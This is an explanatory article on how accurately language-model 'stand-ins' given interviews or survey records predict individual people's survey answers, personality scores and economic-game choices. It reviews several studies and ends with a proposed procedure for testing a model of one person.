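*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of this kind that includes long interviews. An AI interviewer spent about two hours talking to each of 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances), took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

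The first version of the study used the language model GPT-4o and became known for a normalised accuracy of 85%. In the November 2026 version, the main stand-ins use Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from the company Anthropic. The best of them received a participant's interview transcript and survey answers, without the answers it had to predict. The researchers scored 150 survey questions, after removing 27 that overlapped with interview questions. The last column shows how far each method got from the commonest answer towards the participants' own retest:

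| Method | Matches | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Stand-in given age, sex, race, party and ideology | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Stand-in given the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Stand-in given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants | 72.6% | 91% | 66% |
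| Smaller language model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone gives a normalised accuracy of 75% without using any information about the individual. The best prompted stand-in's 92% therefore makes it seem closer to the participants than it was. It covered two thirds of the distance from 75% to 100%, still a substantial improvement on using only someone's demographics.

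The decision trees did about as well without a language model, but they had to learn from roughly 840 other people's answers to each question. With 200 people's answers, they reached 69.8%. The stand-in needed no answers from other people, so it is more useful for questions that nobody has answered yet. Some of its success came from looking up answers in the interviews, though. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews stated the answer to about one scored question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more.

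For the 52 yes-or-no questions, we can set limits on how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the participants' own noise. The best prompted stand-in matched 83.8% of answers, while participants matched 88.4% of their own. If all the inconsistency came from questions that people answered by tossing a coin, a steady model that knew everyone's usual answers would match 88.4%. If the inconsistency was spread evenly over people and questions, such a model would match 93.8%. So of the stand-in's 16.2 points of disagreement, between 6.2 and 11.6 come from noise, and between 4.6 and 10.0 come from the stand-in failing to predict people's usual answers. Asking participants the same questions more times would narrow these ranges.

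This calculation assumes that people didn't remember their first answers. They may have, because their consistency over two weeks exceeded published reliability estimates for 108 of the 131 questions that the researchers could compare. If memory helped, the participants' judgments were less consistent than they appeared in the retest, and the calculation slightly understates how well the stand-in did.

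### Steadier than the people they imitate

Park and colleagues also ran the stand-ins for 200 participants a second time with identical settings. The table shows how often the interview-based stand-ins and the same 200 people repeated their answers:

| | Stand-ins | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey questions | 96% | 80% |
| Personality questions | 92% | 58% |
| Choices in economic games | 89% | 53% |

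The stand-ins that also had survey answers were almost as steady, at 95%, 91% and 87%. Some people may have changed their minds between sessions, but probably few changed many of their attitudes in two weeks.

A stand-in's consistency depends on the language model. Park and colleagues reran GPT-4o stand-ins for 100 participants, and these repeated 79% of their survey answers, compared with 81% for the participants. The amounts of inconsistency were similar, but the stand-ins could have changed their answers to questions that the participants always answered the same way. GPT-4o's interview-based stand-ins also matched fewer of the participants' answers than Claude's did, 65.6% against 69.4%.

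A forecaster who needs answers that vary as the person's do might have a steady stand-in give probabilities, then draw answers from them. When Park and colleagues asked their stand-ins for probabilities, the results were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. Stand-ins given both the interview and the survey answers had an average squared error 28% lower than that of forecasting the sample's split of answers for every person.

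A well-calibrated 70% chance of a yes can mean two things. The person may say yes on 70% of occasions, or 70% of similar people may always say yes and the data doesn't show whether this person is one of them. If the stand-in answered at random with these odds, two runs would disagree 42% of the time, even if the person always gave the same answer. The probabilities need checking against the person's answers to repeated questions before anyone uses them to copy that person's inconsistency.

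The stand-ins were also too consistent from one question to another. The average strength of the correlation between pairs of survey questions was 0.21 for the best prompted stand-ins and 0.12 for the participants. These stand-ins' answers also followed political ideology more closely, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the participants. A stand-in for a liberal with a few conservative opinions may therefore miss some of those opinions. The decision trees had the same problem to a lesser degree, so part of it comes from making a best guess for each answer, whatever the method.

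### Subtracting the average answer

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) shows how to separate what a model has learned about people in general from what it has learned about one person. The method puts answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracts the average answer to each question. If the average is 60 and someone answers 80, then 70 when asked again, their deviations are 20 and 10. A model that predicts 60 for everyone is often close, but it predicts none of these deviations.

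They then split the deviations into a stable part and noise, which requires repeated answers. They took these from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (*Database Report*, 2025) collected to test stand-ins. 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions over four sessions. The last session repeated 88 earlier questions, most of which came from classic experiments on judgment and decision-making or asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price.

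If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated and equally large, the two deviations have only their stable part in common. Then

correlation between the two deviations = variance of the stable part / total variance of the deviations

Across 49 questions with ordered answers, the correlation between a person's earlier and later answers was 0.612, so about 61% of the variance was stable and 39% was noise. A model that predicted the stable part exactly would explain 61% of the variance in a single set of answers. The person's own earlier answers also contain noise, so they would explain 0.612², or about 37%. The stand-in explained 5.3%.

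Noise can't be the main reason for such a low figure. The stand-in left about 95% of the variance unexplained, and stable differences between people accounted for 56 of those 95 percentage points.

Normalised accuracy, which gives partial credit for near misses, hid almost all of this. Toubia and colleagues had reported a normalised accuracy of 88% for the same stand-ins. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that calculation, the stand-ins scored 89.0%, while predicting the average of other people's answers scored 92.6%. The average also scored higher than the stand-ins in the three other datasets they examined.

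The stable part has two components. Some people give higher answers than others to most questions, which accounted for 6.4 of the 61 points. The other 54.8 points came from people's views on particular questions, as when an otherwise generous person won't pay more for coffee. The stand-in recovered about a third of the first component but only a tenth of the second, while a person's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the second.

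The stand-in predicted people's particular views much better when their records were relevant to the question. On ten questions about support for government policies, its predictions accounted for 13.4% of the variance in deviations. On 29 other questions they accounted for 0.4%, although people's particular views were about equally stable in both groups.

Relevance also helps explain why Park and colleagues' results look so much better. On survey questions with ordered answers, their interview-based stand-ins correlated at 0.66 with participants after correction for noise on both sides. Squaring this suggests that they captured about 44% of the stable differences between people. In the economic games, the corrected correlation was 0.19, or about 4% when squared. The comparison is rough because the two corrections use different kinds of correlation, but both results came from the same language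 model and interviews.

Training a model on people's answers may not solve the problem. Ahn and colleagues found that a version of the Twin-2K-500 stand-in trained this way recovered less than a tenth as much of people's question-specific views as the untrained version. In another dataset, a trained model explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations in the studies it had trained on, but only 0.7% in new ones. The trained model that reached 75.2% for Park and colleagues had also learned from other participants' answers to the questions it was predicting.

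### Nineteen studies with new questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation. It compared each person's answers with those of a stand-in given that person's answers to the original questions. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the two answers, with distance measured as a share of the scale. The correlation measures how well the stand-ins predicted who would give higher answers to the same question.

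| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Using the full record of more than 500 answers instead of 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy, but it did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. One model predicts 3 for both, and another predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

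(The correlation isn't zero for a model that knows nothing about the person because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model could respond to those differences.)

Participants answered the new questions only once, so the study can't show directly how much of the shortfall was noise. If 61% of the variance in deviations was stable, as in Twin-2K-500, a perfect model of the stable part would have had a correlation of about 0.78. Noise alone therefore can't explain the average correlation of 0.20 unless people answered the new questions far less consistently than the old ones.

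The stand-ins also varied too little from person to person. Their answers had a smaller spread than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were on average closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

### The wrong mistakes

A stand-in that is wrong as often as a person may still make different mistakes. In Twin-2K-500, participants estimated how many African countries belong to the United Nations after seeing a high or low number, which tends to pull people's estimates towards it. About 10% of people gave the correct answer, 54, compared with 98.8% of the stand-ins. About 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk, compared with 4% of the stand-ins.

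Another task tested whether people settle on the best strategy for a repeated guess. If a light is green 70% of the time, for example, the best strategy is to guess green every time. About 30% of participants chose the best strategy, whereas the stand-ins always did.

Newer language models have not removed the difference. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used six other models to build stand-ins for the same people. These were 68% to 72% accurate, about the same as the original stand-ins, but for most questions their answers correlated with people's answers at below 0.30. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 classic effects in human judgment that the dataset includes. All six always chose the best guessing strategy.

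A model may reproduce an effect only because its training data described it. Peng and colleagues found that models standing in for people strongly tended to accept a preselected option in a well-known experiment, but not in a new experiment on the same tendency. To test whether a model makes a person's mistakes, a tester should therefore write new problems.

The economic games give weaker evidence of excessive rationality. Park and colleagues worked out which choice in each game would earn the player the most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average choice of the best-informed stand-ins was 0.043 closer to that choice than the participants' average. For stand-ins with only demographic facts, the difference was 0.042, so interviews and surveys didn't reduce it. The participants' retest differed from their first session by 0.013 on the same measure.

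Most of this excess came from one game, in which players could contribute to a shared pot and got back 50 cents for each dollar they put in. People contributed 74% of their money on average and the stand-ins 56%. But in a game where sending money to a partner was profitable on average, people sent 68% and the stand-ins 52%, so the stand-ins were further from the profitable choice. With no personal information, the same language model contributed 50% in the first game and sent 50% in the second. The stand-ins may therefore have stayed close to the model's default choices rather than calculated their earnings. Either way, they predicted individuals poorly. Their average error in the games was 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting the sample's average every time and 0.21 for the participants' own retest.

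### A test for a model of one person

These results suggest a procedure for testing a model of one person:

1. Choose about 200 questions of the kind the model will face, and keep the person's answers to them out of its records. Include new problems with known answers if the model is supposed to reproduce mistakes.
2. Ask the person every question twice, a few weeks apart, hidden among other questions. Ask about 20 of the questions five times, including some easy ones, to find the person's usual answers and how often they depart from them.
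3. Run the model as many times as the person answers, with the settings it will have in use. Change the order of the options between runs, as for the person, and record its probabilities as well as its answers.
4. Score simple alternatives on the same questions. These should include the commonest answer among other people, the same language model without the person's records, and the same language model with the records of someone similar. If enough other people have answered the questions, add a statistical model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared 37 language models with a survey of Lithuanian employees. On their measure of how well a set of answers reproduces the patterns in the survey, the best language model scored 0.81 and a statistical model fitted to other respondents scored 0.82. The real answers of the people the language models were imitating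 scored 0.89.
5. Check that any lead over these alternatives is larger than chance would produce. If two models give different answers to 60 of 200 yes-or-no questions, one needs about 15 more correct answers than the other, a lead of roughly 8 percentage points. The best prompted stand-in's lead of 13.5 points over the commonest answer would pass this test, but a lead of five points would not.
6. Compare the model's most common answers with the person's, especially on questions that the person always answers the same way. Disagreements there show that the model misses the person. Then compare how often each of them departs from their most common answer, and on which questions. Differences there show that it misses the person's noise.
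7. Compare the mistakes themselves. If the person and the model each get 30 of 100 problems wrong, unrelated mistakes would coincide on about nine problems. Hard problems catch many people, so the overlap should also be larger than the model's overlap with other people's mistakes. Where both are wrong, check whether they give the same wrong answer.

Different failures call for different repairs:

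| Result | What the model misses | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its usual answers match the person's, but it hardly ever departs from them | The person's noise | Nothing, if the aim is to smooth. To forecast, fit probabilities to the person's repeats |
| It contradicts answers that the person gives every time | The person | Add records that bear on those questions, or ask the person |
| It varies as much as the person, but on different questions | The pattern of the person's noise, and perhaps the person | Take its most common answer over several runs and test that |
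| It answers correctly where the person makes a recurring mistake | The person's biases | Keep it for advice, but don't use it to predict the person's mistakes |
| It does no better than the commonest answer | Whatever sets the person apart | Use the commonest answer, which is cheaper |

A tester should rerun the test whenever the underlying language model changes, because GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 differed so much in steadiness when given the same interviews.
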